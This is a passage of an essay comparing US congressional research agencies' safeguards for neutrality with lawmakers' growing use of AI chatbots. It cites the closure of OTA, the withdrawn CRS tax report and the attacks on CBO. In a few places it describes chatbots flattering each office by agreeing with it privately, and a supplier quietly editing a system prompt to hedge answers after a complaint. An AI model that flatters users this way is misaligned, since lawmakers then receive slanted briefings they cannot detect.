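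When the committee is about to approve the bill, its staff ask CBO for a formal estimate. The analysts take the text as written and compare spending under the bill with CBO's baseline, a ten-year projection of the budget under current law. They also have to predict how many eligible commuters will claim the pass. If 60% do, it costs $720 million a year, or $7.2 billion over ten years if prices and population stay the same. If 70% do, the ten-year cost is $8.4 billion. To choose a rate, analysts might look at take-up of similar benefits and call transit agencies and academics. The Congressional Budget Office's *10 things to know* describes the goal as an estimate in the middle of the range of likely outcomes. If the bill also created a tax credit, the law would require CBO to use figures for that part from the Joint Committee on Taxation, a separate congressional staff.

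Reviewers at several levels at CBO then check the estimate, including whether it is consistent with the agency's other work. If CBO had assumed 60% take-up for a Democrat's transit bill last year, it would have to justify assuming 80% for a similar Republican bill. CBO sends the finished estimate to the bill's sponsor, the chair and senior minority member of the committee, and the Budget Committees, and posts it online soon afterwards. Because the estimate has to explain its basis, an opponent who thinks 60% is too low can challenge that number directly.

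CBO also publishes its longer reports even if the requester withdraws the request when the work is nearly complete. This limits the selective briefing that Kamenica and Gentzkow analysed, because a committee chair can still choose the question but can't suppress an unwelcome answer at the last minute. With a chatbot, an office that dislikes the answer can ask again, and nobody else will know about the first one.

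### Showing drafts to critics

The people best placed to notice what a briefing leaves out are those who lose by the omission, and several agencies show them drafts.

GAO sends its draft to the government body it has audited, and normally prints the reply in the final report. The audited body has a strong incentive to point out missing facts. Unlike CBO and CRS, GAO also routinely recommends changes for agencies to make. Its recommendations cause less partisan trouble than recommendations from CBO or CRS would, because GAO mostly judges whether a programme meets goals that Congress has already written into law.

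OTA gave critics a larger role. Once its bipartisan board approved a study, OTA staff set up an advisory panel of experts and interested parties. A study of pesticides might bring together chemical firms, farmers and environmental groups. Panel members commented on drafts but didn't vote on the findings, for which OTA took sole responsibility. This let staff hear every objection without having to weaken the report to get everyone's agreement. The finished report set out policy options with their advantages and drawbacks, and left the choice to Congress. The main problem was that a full study often took well over a year, too long for a committee with a bill to finish by summer.

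POST gets much of the benefit in a shorter format. For a typical POSTnote, a briefing of about four pages, the author interviews people in universities, industry, government and charities, and outside experts review the draft. POST then publishes it without recommendations. First Branch Forecast calls POST the "gold standard" for openness and two-way contact with the public, and says that CRS, by contrast, discouraged its staff from engaging with academic colleagues.

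Outside experts with a variety of views review the Congressional Budget Office's (CBO's) reports. For cost estimates, CBO's analysts consult outsiders first, and the agency then reviews the estimates internally. CBO also considers the political activity and financial interests of the people on its two advisory panels, which makes it easier to discount their advice.

### Why an agency with many masters stays neutral

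Written rules don't fully explain why these agencies stay nonpartisan. CBO's director serves a short, renewable term that either chamber can end by a simple vote. Those rules seem to give the director a reason to please the majority.

In *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996), a study of OTA, the political scientist Bruce Bimber argues that neutrality is a survival strategy for an expert agency whose budget is controlled by politicians. The president's budget office serves only the president, so it gains by helping the president win, and it became more political over time. An agency of Congress serves two parties, two chambers and dozens of committees. If it helps one of them win a fight, it antagonizes another that also has a say over its budget. Its safest course is to keep its own policy views out of its work and let every side see that it has done so. An agency can do this even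 if its staff have strong opinions.

OTA seems to have learned this from experience. In its early years, critics saw it as a tool of Senator Edward Kennedy, who chaired its board. Later directors worked to change that image by serving both parties and offering options instead of recommendations.

Suppose that favouring the majority party would raise an agency's budget by 5% if that party keeps power at the next election, and cut it by 20% if the other party wins. Favouritism then pays only if the chance of a change in power is below one in five. But fear of the next election can't fully explain why agencies stayed neutral, because Democrats held the House without a break from 1955 to 1995. Bimber's emphasis on rivals who hold power at the same time fits that period better, since committees competed with one another and Republicans ran the Senate for six of those years.

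The argument also implies that neutrality is safest when power in Congress is dispersed. If party leaders take control of budgets and bills, an agency answers to fewer people and has less reason to satisfy all sides. First Branch Forecast describes such a shift in the House after the 1994 election, when leaders took power from committees, closed OTA and cut staff at CRS and GAO by more than 20%. OTA's reputation for neutrality didn't save it. Few members will spend political capital to defend an agency that never helps anyone win, even if it has few enemies.

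Professional habit is a competing explanation for this neutrality. Alice Rivlin, founding director of the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), stressed impartiality in a staff memo that the agency still cites in *Objectivity*, and CBO hires people partly for their ability to do nonpartisan work. People trained this way might stay neutral for some time after the incentive weakened. The two explanations are hard to separate while habit and incentive both favor neutrality.

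Bimber's logic doesn't make AI companies' tools neutral, even though the companies also sell to both parties. An agency publishes one report that everyone reads, so it can satisfy rivals only by being fair to all of them. A chatbot writes a new answer for each user, so it can satisfy rival offices by agreeing with each of them in private, which is sycophancy. CRS could in principle do the same in its confidential memos, but the same analyst may well handle requests from both offices, and colleagues review the memos against reports that anyone can read.

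### When neutrality makes analysis timid

An agency can also avoid giving offence by saying very little. Critics have accused CRS of this since 2004, when its management told staff to be neutral in public. The R Street Institute's *The struggle between objectivity vs. neutrality continues at the Congressional Research Service* reproduces a memorandum in which worried staff complained that CRS had become a "neutral compiler of facts and opinions" on some controversial topics. Kevin Kosar, a former CRS analyst quoted by First Branch Forecast, recalled a time when managers told analysts not to end reports with a section called "conclusion". The staff union testified in 2019 that authors were choosing to scale back ambitious work because they feared how managers would react.

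The critics have a good legal argument. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Behind the Scenes at the Congressional Research Service*, the former analyst Richard Grimmett points out that the law requires CRS to work without partisan bias but never requires it to be neutral. The statute directs CRS to help committees in "determining the advisability" of proposals. CRS analysts now open their testimony by saying that the agency takes no position on the desirability of any policy. That practice is consistent with the statute, under which the committee decides and CRS only assists. But an analyst can't help much with that decision without judging which claims are true.

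The dispute is easier to settle when findings are kept separate from recommendations. An analyst who has read the evidence should be willing to state a finding, such as "Congestion charges reduce traffic." "Congress should pay for congestion charges" is a recommendation, which depends on how much weight a member gives to drivers, bus passengers and taxpayers. If nine sound studies find a fall in traffic and one doesn't, a briefing that gives each side a paragraph misleads its reader while appearing fair. A system prompt that requires two sides to every answer can lead a chatbot to make the same mistake.

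Most of this criticism comes from current and former staff, some of whom had clashed with management. First Branch Forecast, which largely shares their view, admits that outsiders' understanding of CRS is mostly anecdotal. A fair test would have independent experts read a sample of old and new reports with the dates removed and judge whether each states what the evidence supports.

CBO does commit itself to a number, but the rules for calculating it can contain value choices. The estimate for the transit pass would show its cost to the Treasury but not its value to a cleaner who can now afford the bus. A programme that costs money for ten years and saves it afterwards looks worse in a ten-year window than it is. Conventional estimates also assume that a bill leaves the size of the economy unchanged, unless Congress directs otherwise. These conventions frame almost every bill by making its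 budget cost the most prominent fact about it.

Sponsors can exploit the conventions too. CBO doesn't guess whether Congress will later extend a programme. A sponsor who makes the transit pass expire after five years therefore cuts its estimated ten-year cost from $7.2 billion to $3.6 billion, even if everybody expects Congress to renew it. Every figure in the estimate would be correct, but a hurried reader would misjudge the cost.

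CBO's defence is that it publishes its rules and applies them to everyone. It also sometimes adds information about effects beyond the ten-year window and estimates what would happen if Congress extended expiring policies. The slant in a cost estimate is much easier to correct for than a chatbot's because it always runs in the same known direction. An experienced staffer knows to look at the expiry date first, but a staffer in their first year may not.

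### How accurate and how trusted the agencies are

CBO is the easiest of the agencies to check, because it publishes projections that can later be compared with outcomes. It regularly makes that comparison itself, and also compares its projections with those of other forecasters. *CBO's Revenue Forecasting Record*, a review it published in 2015, found that its revenue projections had been slightly too high on average. The overestimate was larger for projections made six years ahead than for those made two years ahead, mainly because forecasters rarely predict recessions. CBO's reviews of its economic forecasts have generally found them about as accurate as those of the administration and private forecasters.

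Individual estimates can miss by much more. In 2010, CBO expected about 21 million people to buy health insurance through the Affordable Care Act's exchanges in 2016. Only about half as many did. Anyone can make that comparison because the 2010 estimate is public.

Because CBO aims for the middle of the likely range, outsiders can also check its estimates for bias. If it succeeds, about half its estimates should turn out too high and half too low. If 15 out of 20 unrelated estimates were too high, chance would be an unlikely explanation, since a fair coin gives 15 or more heads in 20 tosses only about 2% of the time. Real forecasts are harder to judge because one recession can push many of them off in the same direction. Most cost estimates also have no outcome to compare with, because most bills never become law.

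GAO tracks what happens to its recommendations, and in recent years agencies have carried out roughly 70–80% of them within four years. This is good evidence that officials find the advice usable, though they may also prefer easy recommendations to awkward ones.

There is much less evidence about the accuracy of CRS's work. Its annual reports give the number of requests, memos and website visits, and First Branch Forecast notes that the totals have barely moved in a decade. These figures show that CRS is busy and that offices keep using it. The 2024 survey of senior congressional staff covered access to nonpartisan expertise, not its accuracy. Praise from politicians is even weaker evidence. The chair of the Committee on House Administration commended CRS in 2026 for decades of "authoritative, trusted, and transparent analysis", but did so in a speech opening a hearing with the agency's director.

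British evidence has a similar gap. POST surveyed 157 people for a 2017 study of how Parliament uses research, but the study relied on people's accounts of their work and didn't time or observe them.

The lack of an error rate for CRS matters when someone proposes to replace part of its work. Donfried told Congress that fewer than 3% of AI-written bill summaries had met the agency's standards, according to FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI* (2026). To compare human and AI summaries fairly, reviewers would have to grade both for the same bills without knowing which were which.

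## When the agencies' neutrality was challenged

Politicians who dislike an agency's findings can cut its budget, discredit its staff, demand changes to a report or replace the person in charge. American politicians have tried all of these since 1995, and the resulting disputes show which protections worked. These disputes are a skewed sample, because complaints that an agency settled quietly never reached the newspapers.

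### The closing of OTA

By 1995 OTA had produced about 750 studies and papers, and it cost $22 million a year. Republicans had just taken control of both chambers and wanted to shrink government, starting with Congress. Ron Packard, who managed Congress's own budget bill in the House, left OTA out of it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, Packard conceded that OTA had done a good job but argued that CRS, GAO, the National Academies or private contractors could do the same work.

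OTA had supporters in both parties. Amo Houghton, a Republican, proposed moving it into the Library of Congress with $15 million. The American Institute of Physics' *Office of Technology Assessment Survives First Vote* (1995) reports that the House rejected this by 214 to 213, and that Democrats then accused Republican leaders of ignoring two members who were trying to vote. The leaders agreed to a second vote, which OTA's supporters won by 220 to 204. The institute's *Senate Votes to Terminate OTA; Action Shifts to Conference Committee* (1995) reports that the Senate rejected a similar rescue by 54 to 45, although two Republicans and four Democrats had sponsored it. Negotiators from the two chambers then removed the funding, which was enough to close OTA that September. Congress never repealed the law that created it.

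CBO did much better in the same budget bill. The Congressional Record's *Legislative Branch Appropriations Act, 1996* (1995) shows that the House voted 260 to 159 to give CBO an extra $1.1 million, about half an hour after it saved OTA. A law passed earlier that year let members object to bills that would impose large costs on states and local governments, and it relied on CBO to estimate those costs. Dick Armey, the House majority leader, voted against OTA and for the CBO money.

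No bill needed an OTA study to proceed. Only committee chairs, OTA's board and its director could start one, so most members had never ordered anything from the agency. Many studies also came too late. Robert Walker, a Republican who had chaired the House science committee, complained in 2001 that they often arrived well after Congress had decided. Even a more popular OTA might have closed, because the new majority had promised cuts and the agency was small enough to close without much disruption.

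### Louis Fisher's interview

In January 2006, Louis Fisher, a CRS specialist in the separation of powers, discussed his report on whistleblowers with a reporter. In Government Executive's *Report finds government whistleblowers lack adequate protections* (2006), he argued that Congress and the courts had deferred too much to the executive branch. Three days after the interview, his supervisor gave him a memo warning that readers would now assume his work "cannot be presumed to be balanced", according to the Wall Street Journal article reproduced in History News Network's *Expert on Congress's Power Claims He Was Muzzled for Faulting Bush*. Fisher wrote a long rebuttal and asked for a new supervisor.

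Senator Robert Byrd, a Democrat, defended Fisher publicly in February. In March, the Library of Congress moved Fisher from CRS to its Law Library. By his own account in *Statement by Louis Fisher for the Committee on House Administration* (2019), he testified to committees eleven times over the next five years and kept taking positions.

CRS's director, Daniel Mulhollan, had argued for restraint two years earlier, saying that CRS could not serve Congress if one side came to see its analysts as committed to a position (quoted in Federation of American Scientists, *More Turmoil at the Congressional Research Service*, 2006). This worry is reasonable, since a member who reads an analyst's criticism of a president in the newspaper may well distrust that analyst's next memo. But an analyst who keeps quiet still has the opinion, and the memo's readers won't know to allow for it.

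Managers may also have overestimated how much offence Fisher caused. They had first admonished him in 2004, after a newspaper column cited his article on the Iraq War and Henry Hyde, a Republican committee chair, wrote to the paper to object. Fisher called Hyde's office and learned that Hyde had objected to the column, not the article. CRS was also cautious about criticism of Democrats. First Branch Forecast notes that in 2009 CRS fired Morris Davis, a former military prosecutor, for criticising the Obama administration's detention policy in a newspaper.

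### The tax report that CRS withdrew

On September 14, 2012, CRS gave Congress a report by the economist Thomas Hungerford, which found no correlation since 1945 between top tax rates and economic growth. The conclusion pleased Democrats but not Republicans. Twelve days later, an aide to the Senate Republican leader, Mitch McConnell, told CRS by email that the paper was so flawed that "a retraction should be considered". A senior CRS official read this as a request to withdraw the paper. CRS withdrew it on September 28, according to Roll Call's *Emails Reveal GOP Concerns About Withdrawn CRS Tax Rate Report* (2012). Weisman (2012) reported in *Nonpartisan Tax Report Withdrawn After G.O.P. Protest* that the agency's economics leadership had advised against the withdrawal.

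Almost nobody noticed the withdrawal at first. Senator Chuck Schumer, a Democrat, cited the report in a speech a week and a half later. After the story broke in November, senior Democrats demanded an explanation. CRS's director, Mary Mazanec, replied that the agency had never withdrawn a report "solely at the direction" of a congressional office, but refused to say whether any office had asked it to withdraw this one. The confidentiality that normally protects members who ask CRS for help also concealed who had complained about the report.

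CRS reissued the report on December 13, after the presidential election, with the same conclusion and a new section on methods. Roll Call's *Both Sides Claim Victory in CRS Revision of Tax Report* (2012) compared the two versions. The new one used "high-income tax payers" instead of "the very rich", and "this analysis finds no conclusive evidence" of a link instead of Hungerford's original "there is no conclusive evidence".

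Some of these changes improved the report. The second wording is more accurate, because one study of one country can't establish that no evidence exists anywhere. The Tax Foundation, a think tank that usually favours lower taxes, went further and argued that Hungerford's methods could not have detected a link even if there was one. CRS could have kept the original online with a notice while it added the methods section to answer this criticism. Instead, the report was missing for eleven weeks, including the end of an election campaign in which tax was a major issue.

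### Attacks on CBO in 2017 and 2025

In 2017, CBO estimated that Republican bills to replace the Affordable Care Act would leave over 20 million more people without health insurance by 2026. Republican leaders replied that CBO was guessing how people would behave once they no longer had to buy insurance, and that it had already overestimated enrolment under the existing law (Washington Times, 2017). The second point was correct. All eight former CBO directors, from both parties, then signed a letter to congressional leaders. They conceded nothing on integrity, but on accuracy they claimed only that CBO's estimates were better "on average" than those of less informed people (Axios, 2017).

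The former directors were defending their old agency, so their support was partly predictable. The Republican signatories' support is more persuasive because they were contradicting their own party. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, one of these Republicans, read the letter aloud on national radio. CBO did not withdraw its estimates, and the repeal effort failed in the Senate a week later.

The next large fight was over President Trump's 2025 budget law. In June 2025, CBO estimated that the House version would cut taxes by $3.75 trillion over ten years, add $2.4 trillion to deficits and leave 10.9 million more people uninsured (Mascaro, 2025, *Trump tax bill will add $2.4 trillion to the deficit*). The White House press secretary called CBO partisan. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, argued that it had misjudged revenue after the 2017 tax cuts by more than $1.5 trillion.

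Because CBO had published its old projections, outsiders could check Scalise's claim. The Dispatch's *Republicans Take Aim at the CBO's Math* found that by 2024 revenue had indeed exceeded the forecast by about $1.5 trillion, but that most of the excess came in 2022, when inflation reached 9%. Adjusted for inflation, revenue in 2023 was $3.6 trillion, compared with CBO's projection of $3.7 trillion. Budget experts at the Heritage Foundation and the Cato Institute, neither of which favors high taxes, told The Dispatch that Congress should take CBO's numbers seriously.

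The White House disputed CBO's estimate for the bill, but its rebuttal relied on another CBO forecast, that tariffs would cut deficits by $2.8 trillion. Congress passed the bill despite the estimate, and CBO put the cost of the final version at $3.4 trillion. CBO remained free to publish its estimates, but nobody had to act on them.

### The dismissal of the Librarian of Congress

President Trump fired the Librarian of Congress, Carla Hayden, by email on May 8, 2025. NPR (2025) reported that the White House cited diversity programmes and books it considered unsuitable for children. The White House did not name CRS as a target, but the Librarian appoints the head of CRS, and Trump tried to install Todd Blanche, the deputy attorney general, as acting Librarian. That would have put a senior executive official in charge of the institution that handles members' confidential research requests.

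Library staff did not accept Blanche. Robert Newlen, a former interim director of CRS, took over under the Library's own succession rules (Publishers Weekly, 2025). A biography submitted to House appropriators still listed him as acting Librarian in early 2026 (U.S. House of Representatives, *Robert Randolph Newlen*, 2026). Critics feared that the White House would meddle with CRS, but the reporting on the standoff describes no case in which it did.

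The courts have not settled who controls the Library. Trump also fired Shira Perlmutter, who runs the Library's Copyright Office, and she sued. An appeals panel ruled 2–1 that the post belongs to the legislative branch, KRDO reported. In June 2026, the Supreme Court let her stay for now without deciding the underlying case, according to Roll Call's *Supreme Court says Library of Congress official can stay in job* (2026). The administration has since asked the appeals court again for permission to remove her.

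### Which protections held

| Protection | Where it helped | Where it fell short |
|---|---|---|
| A law guaranteeing the agency's existence or independence | An appeals court relied on the Copyright Office's place in the legislative branch | OTA closed with its law intact, and CRS's statutory independence did not keep the tax report online |
| Work that Congress's own rules require | CBO gained money in 1995 | It did not stop Congress from passing the 2025 law |
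| Defenders in both parties | Former directors backed CBO in 2017 | OTA had them and still lost |
| Published methods and past results | Outsiders could check the 2025 claims about CBO | The first version of the tax report explained its methods too briefly |
| Succession rules | Newlen took charge of the Library in 2025 | They did not prevent Hayden's dismissal |

Congress's reliance on an agency's work seems to have protected it better than members' admiration did. Members praised OTA while voting to close it, whereas CBO's loudest critics kept using its numbers. Supporters had more success when they had a specific document to defend. Democrats could demand the return of the tax report by name, but nobody could name the studies that would be lost if OTA closed.

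Individual analysts had less protection than their agencies. CRS's budget and legal status did not change after the disputes over Fisher and Hungerford, but Fisher left and CRS reissued Hungerford's report with softer wording. Later complaints of self-censorship at CRS suggest that some of their colleagues became more cautious as a result.

### The charge that the agencies are biased or slow

Political donations by CBO staff are not Republicans' best argument against the agency. The White House press secretary said that CBO staff had given money to Democrats and none to Republicans since 2000, according to NOTUS's *Leavitt Dismisses CBO as a 'Partisan' Institution That Can't Be Trusted*. Even if that is true, it shows the donors' politics, not whether their estimates are wrong. Riedl's *Republicans, Quit Blaming the CBO for Those Big, Ugly Numbers* points out that CBO restricts political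 activity by some staff and that its director since 2019, Phillip Swagel, is a Republican economist.

The more serious charge is that honest analysts share professional assumptions that push their results in one direction. In 2012, Senator Orrin Hatch's chief economist made this complaint about CRS's work on tax. Adam Michel of the Cato Institute thinks that CBO and Congress's tax estimators "mildly understate" the economic benefits of tax cuts. If Michel is right, a reader should adjust their estimates, but probably not by much. For the June 2025 bill to add nothing to deficits, extra growth would have had to bring in $2.4 trillion, or 64% of the value of the tax cuts. Michel himself called it "pure fantasy" that the bill wouldn't add to the debt.

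OTA faced a similar accusation in 1984, when the Heritage Foundation accused some of its staff of setting out to discredit President Reagan's plan for a missile shield. OTA's director asked three outside analysts to review the disputed study of the plan. They supported the study, but Heritage replied that all three already disliked missile defence. An agency that picks its own reviewers will have trouble convincing its opponents, even if its analysis is sound. In the same paper, Heritage judged OTA's quality controls to be as careful as those of GAO and CBO.

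Democrats have complained about different failings. Sander Levin, the senior Democrat on the House tax committee in 2012, accused CRS of giving way to Republican pressure. On this view, an agency leans towards whoever is likely to cause it trouble, while its reports still look balanced. CRS replied that it weighs all comments and decides for itself. The report was reissued with its conclusion intact, which supports CRS's reply, although the eleven-week gap lends support to Levin's accusation.

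Members of both parties complained about speed, and for OTA the complaints were largely fair. Its supporters replied that staff also gave briefings, testimony and interim papers during a study, but that did not make the full reports any faster. A chatbot would easily have met Walker's complaint, but its speed would not have answered the charge of bias and would have strengthened Packard's argument that somebody else could do the work.

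### How an AI supplier compares

An AI supplier that sells to both parties has some reason to avoid a reputation for partisan slant. But Congress is CBO's only client, whereas it would be a very small client for a large AI company. One advantage is that no appropriations committee can close the company over an unwelcome answer. The executive branch, however, can offer much bigger contracts than Congress and has more ways to create problems for a company. A supplier may therefore worry more about offending the White House than about losing the trust of the minority party's staff.

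Committees can question an agency's analysts in public. At a hearing in 1985, a Republican member suggested that Fisher had written his testimony to suit the Democratic chair. Fisher replied that if the Republican had made the request, "the result would have been the same". A committee can also summon an AI company's executives, who can explain how they trained the model but probably not why it gave one office a particular memo. Asking the model produces new text, which may not describe what shaped the memo. However, the committee had to take Fisher's word for it, whereas anyone can run the swap test on a chatbot to see whether its answer changes with the asker's party.

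Agencies also correct themselves publicly. In 1992, GAO reported that a presidential power to veto individual spending items could have saved up to $70 billion over six years. Fisher analyzed the same data for Senator Byrd and found savings of $2–3 billion at most. The head of GAO then wrote to Byrd that savings might have been "close to zero" and expressed regret for the misleading impression. Anyone who had relied on the first figure could find the letter in the Congressional Record.

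Even an uncorrected mistake is easier to find in a fixed public document. CRS's 2020 history of OTA says that Houghton's amendment did not pass but also quotes a Senate committee report that says the House adopted it. A reader who spots the contradiction can look up the vote.

Suppose the aide who complained about the tax report had written to an AI supplier instead. The supplier might have added a line to the system prompt telling the model to stress the uncertainty about taxes and growth. By the next morning, every office that asked about the subject would have received a more hedged answer. No report would have disappeared from a website, and reporters would have had no two official versions to compare. The change might even have been an improvement, as some of CRS's edits were, but Democrats would not have known there was a change to object to.

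An AI supplier that keeps records of its users' questions could handle errors better than CRS did, because it could contact every office that received a faulty answer. Schumer would then have had a warning before his speech. But the same records would show what each member was asking about, and Hayden's dismissal made people worry about that information.

AI tools also strengthen an argument for cutting Congress's research agencies, which is that others can do their work. Packard argued this about OTA, and First Branch Forecast reports anecdotes that Speaker Newt Gingrich considered closing CRS because partisan think tanks could do the same job. The replacements for OTA arrived slowly. Congress used the National Academies more at first, but soon returned to its earlier level of use. GAO published its first technology assessment in 2002 and had completed only 16 by 2019. A chatbot would fill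 the gap left by a research agency much faster, and congressional offices might not notice the loss of the agency's analysts until they needed someone to check the chatbot's answer.

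## How lawmakers and their staff use AI now

Many lawmakers and their staff now ask chatbots for background, bill summaries and questions to ask at hearings, though no chatbot has replaced a research agency yet. Legislatures don't publish these requests, so outsiders learn about them from interviews, leaked memos, spending records and surveys.

The most detailed account is *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight*, a Washington Post investigation that appeared in The Philadelphia Inquirer in August 2026. The reporters interviewed more than two dozen lawmakers and staffers, some anonymously, and obtained internal policies from both chambers of Congress.

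### How common AI use is

The consultancy Penta Group surveyed 2,060 policymakers and senior staff in Congress, the administration and federal agencies. *AI use surges among policymakers* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that 27% said AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17% in 2025, which puts AI roughly level with experts and web searches. This question comes closer than most survey questions to measuring whether AI steers policymakers' views, but people can't report an influence they haven't noticed. The 27% covers the executive branch as well as Congress.

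Daily use is harder to measure. Agility PR's *2026 Media Habits Report* (2026) put it at 96% among Washington "policy insiders", while Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) put it at 24% among all US adults in February 2026. The 96% figure can't be right for congressional staff. Aubrey Wilson, who trains them for the POPVOX Foundation, a nonprofit that works on modernising legislatures, told Tews (2026), in *Can Congress Use AI?*, that many had still never written a prompt.

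Spending records give a minimum estimate of how much Congress uses AI. CNBC found $113,740 in identifiable AI spending in House payments for the year up to March 2026, 88% of it on ChatGPT. Quartz (2026) reported that the buyers included 44 Democratic and 27 Republican member offices, or about a sixth of the House. The records miss free accounts and tools bundled with other software, so Republican offices may use AI as much as Democratic ones without paying for ChatGPT. POPVOX's *expenditure trend scan* found no payments to named AI vendors in Senate records, although senators talk openly about using AI.

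For *Who Uses AI in Congress?*, Decker ran the Congressional Record through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text. Over the latest three months in the sample, it flagged 25% of documents. It flagged 26% of "extensions of remarks", the written tributes and statements that members add to the record, but only about 3% of floor speeches. These figures are a poor measure of how much lawmakers rely on AI for briefing, because a staffer can rely on an AI memo and then write the speech without AI.

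### Clerical tasks and tasks that shape judgment

Many of the reported uses are clerical. Before a town hall in Natchitoches, Louisiana, a congressman's press secretary asked Claude for a list of local TV stations and newspapers, then phoned each one. District offices use AI to translate federal leaflets. Staff have also asked chatbots for bill titles that form a catchy acronym. People usually notice mistakes in this kind of work quickly, and no policy depends on the results.

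A Republican aide told the Post that his subcommittee had used AI to suggest hearing witnesses and to help write the members' questions. A committee hears only from the people it invites, so a model that tends to name prominent experts could lead it to overlook less-known critics. The hearing transcript would list the witnesses but not show how the committee found them.

Some senators use chatbots themselves. NOTUS's *Lawmakers on Capitol Hill Are Learning to Love AI* reports that Angus King asked Claude for capacity figures on his phone while questioning the energy secretary about cancelled wind and solar projects. King trusts it for data but is wary of its analysis. That distinction is sensible for catching errors, since the secretary could have corrected a wrong number on the spot. Tommy Tuberville uses ChatGPT in a more open-ended way, talking to it about Medicare and Medicaid on long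 drives across Alabama. He compares it to talking to an expert who may not be completely correct but puts you "on the right path". If the chatbot's overall account of an issue is slanted, though, checking individual facts won't reveal the slant.

Other members have used AI on matters they were about to decide:

- Mike Flood, a Republican, asked a chatbot where private equity firms were buying family homes while he worked on a housing bill that the House later passed.
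- Brian Schatz, a Democratic senator, used one to analyse nonprofits' requests for federal grants. He considers AI wrong more often than people are.
- Julie Fedorchak, a Republican, has an office database of bills and constituent material from which ChatGPT writes briefing memos.
- The Republican Study Committee, a group of House conservatives, built a "Byrd Bot" for its $1.6 trillion plan of spending and tax cuts. Bloomberg Government's *House Conservatives Use 'Byrd Bot' AI Tool to Craft Budget Plan* (2026) explains that it drafts text to fit the Senate rule on what a budget bill may contain.

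Summarising a bill takes judgement, because anyone who reduces 300 pages to one has to decide which provisions a member will know about. Roll Call's *Congress has been slow on AI. This staffer tried his own thing* (2026) describes a bot that one House aide, Zachary Florman, built in his spare time to summarise bills coming to the floor and list arguments for and against them. The bot also gives page numbers so that users can check its work, but these don't show what a summary leaves out.

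### What the chambers allow

The House reversed its position on Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, within eighteen months. In March 2024 its administrators blocked Copilot on House computers for fear that it would leak data to outside cloud services, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2024). By September 2025 they were introducing it, according to Axios' *Microsoft Copilot AI lands in the House* (2025). The House bought 6,000 licences. Late that year, the chair of the House Subcommittee on Modernization and Innovation told a hearing that 150 member offices had some of them and that every office could sign up from January. By August 2026 about half the licences were in use.

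The Senate moved more slowly. In 2023 it allowed chatbots only for research and evaluation or with non-sensitive data. In March 2026 its technology office approved ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Copilot for use with official Senate data and offered each employee a free licence for ChatGPT or Gemini, according to FedScoop's *ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot approved for use with Senate data*. The Spokesman-Review's *ChatGPT, other chatbots approved for official use in the Senate* reported that the memo to staff listed "briefing material" and "conducting research and analysis" among Copilot's uses. Claude was not among the approved chatbots, but a month later it was the one Democratic senators most often told NOTUS they used.

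| Legislature | Tools cleared by mid-2026 | Main rules |
|---|---|---|
| US House | Copilot, ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude | No constituent information, deepfakes or personnel decisions; AI may not finalise legislation |
| US Senate | Copilot, ChatGPT, Gemini | No personal or physical-security information; the full policy is not public |
| European Parliament | An in-house platform, still in testing | Staff must label AI-assisted work; members need not |
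| Kansas | No list | No guidelines |

Most of these rules protect the information that staff type into a chatbot and hardly address the influence of its answers. The policy that the Committee on House Administration (2024) approved generally permits AI for internal work that involves no sensitive information and no major decision. A manager has to approve talking points, but an aide who asks for a background memo on crop insurance probably wouldn't need approval, even if the member later bases a vote on it.

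House Copilot's one restriction on content is that it refuses to criticise parties, politicians or political groups. This stops it from writing attack lines, but few slanted briefings contain any. Staff who want partisan material can also use ChatGPT, which the House has cleared too.

Most staff the Post interviewed said they didn't know the rules for using AI, and a former senior Republican staffer described his office's approach as "a free-for-all". In *Testimony Related to the Legislative Branch's Strategic Investment in Artificial Intelligence Technology*, Wilson (2026) told appropriators that staff at every training session were unsure what Congress permitted. Wilson had a reason to stress the confusion because he was requesting money for a new training office, but the Post's interviews also suggest that staff are confused. In theory, penalties for breaking the House rules range from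 losing access to imprisonment, but nobody the Post asked could name a case in which either chamber had disciplined anyone.

Individual offices set their own rules for AI, and some ban it altogether. Senator Elissa Slotkin's staff may use AI to speed up work but not to produce final speeches. They must take training, and the office does unannounced spot checks. Slotkin also holds each employee personally responsible for any information they give her.

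The best-known incident, which broke no rule, occurred in June 2026, when the office of Representative Anna Paulina Luna submitted an amendment to the annual defence bill. The first line of its summary included a time and the words "Claude responded", because a staffer had pasted in a chatbot's answer without removing the label. According to the AI Incident Database (2026), Luna confirmed that her staff had used Claude for the summary but denied that they had used it for the amendment. "Most staff use it," she wrote. The public learned of this only through a copying mistake, so the number of known incidents is almost useless as a measure of how often AI text enters the record.

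### State legislatures with few staff

State lawmakers often have less help and less time than members of Congress. In February 2026, the Kansas House voted on 113 bills in two days. Spending ten minutes on each would have taken almost nineteen hours. Kansas News Service's *Some Kansas lawmakers use AI chatbots in the Statehouse* reports that several lawmakers had used chatbots to summarise a bill before a hearing or vote, or to get background on an unfamiliar issue. Stephanie Sawyer Clayton, a Democrat who reads testimony herself, pointed out that the legislature employs staff to write summaries. But she blamed the schedule for her colleagues' reliance on AI, and thought many had "no other choice".

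In South Dakota, where lawmakers have no full-time staff, Republican state senator Amber Hulse uses AI for policy research, constituent email, speeches and writing legislation. The head of the state's legislative research council told The Economist (2026) that lawyers, editors and researchers still check bills drafted with AI. They can catch a faulty definition, but are much less likely to ask whether the lawmaker saw all the options before choosing one.

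Monique Priestley, a Democrat in the Vermont House, told McQue, in *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?*, that she had used AI tools to compare how states protect the data they hold. The search drew her attention to a California law. After consulting the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, she introduced a bill based on it. The AI tools therefore helped determine which state's law Vermont would consider copying.

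Priestley also recognised the risk of sycophancy in her own work. She said legislators are often building a case for a bill, so their requests invite one-sided evidence. Keeping Pace, a newsletter for congressional aides, may add to the problem by recommending that they tell a chatbot where they work and whom they represent.

### Parliaments and ministers in Europe

The European Parliament tried to restrict AI before it began building its own platform. In February 2026 it switched off the built-in AI features on members' tablets because of data-protection fears, but members and assistants kept using public chatbots. The Next Web's *The European Parliament is building its own AI* reports that about 2,100 people, roughly a fifth of the staff, used AI every day by the time the Parliament was testing its platform, EPGenAI Hub. The Hub offers models from Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and the French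 company Mistral, and its rollout could begin as early as September. It should keep draft laws out of public apps. Assistants who have time could also put the same question to three of the models and compare the answers.

Committee chairs complained about a surge of amendments written in recognisable AI styles, some citing laws that don't exist. Invented laws are fairly easy to spot, but it is much harder to notice convergence among members who asked AI similar questions.

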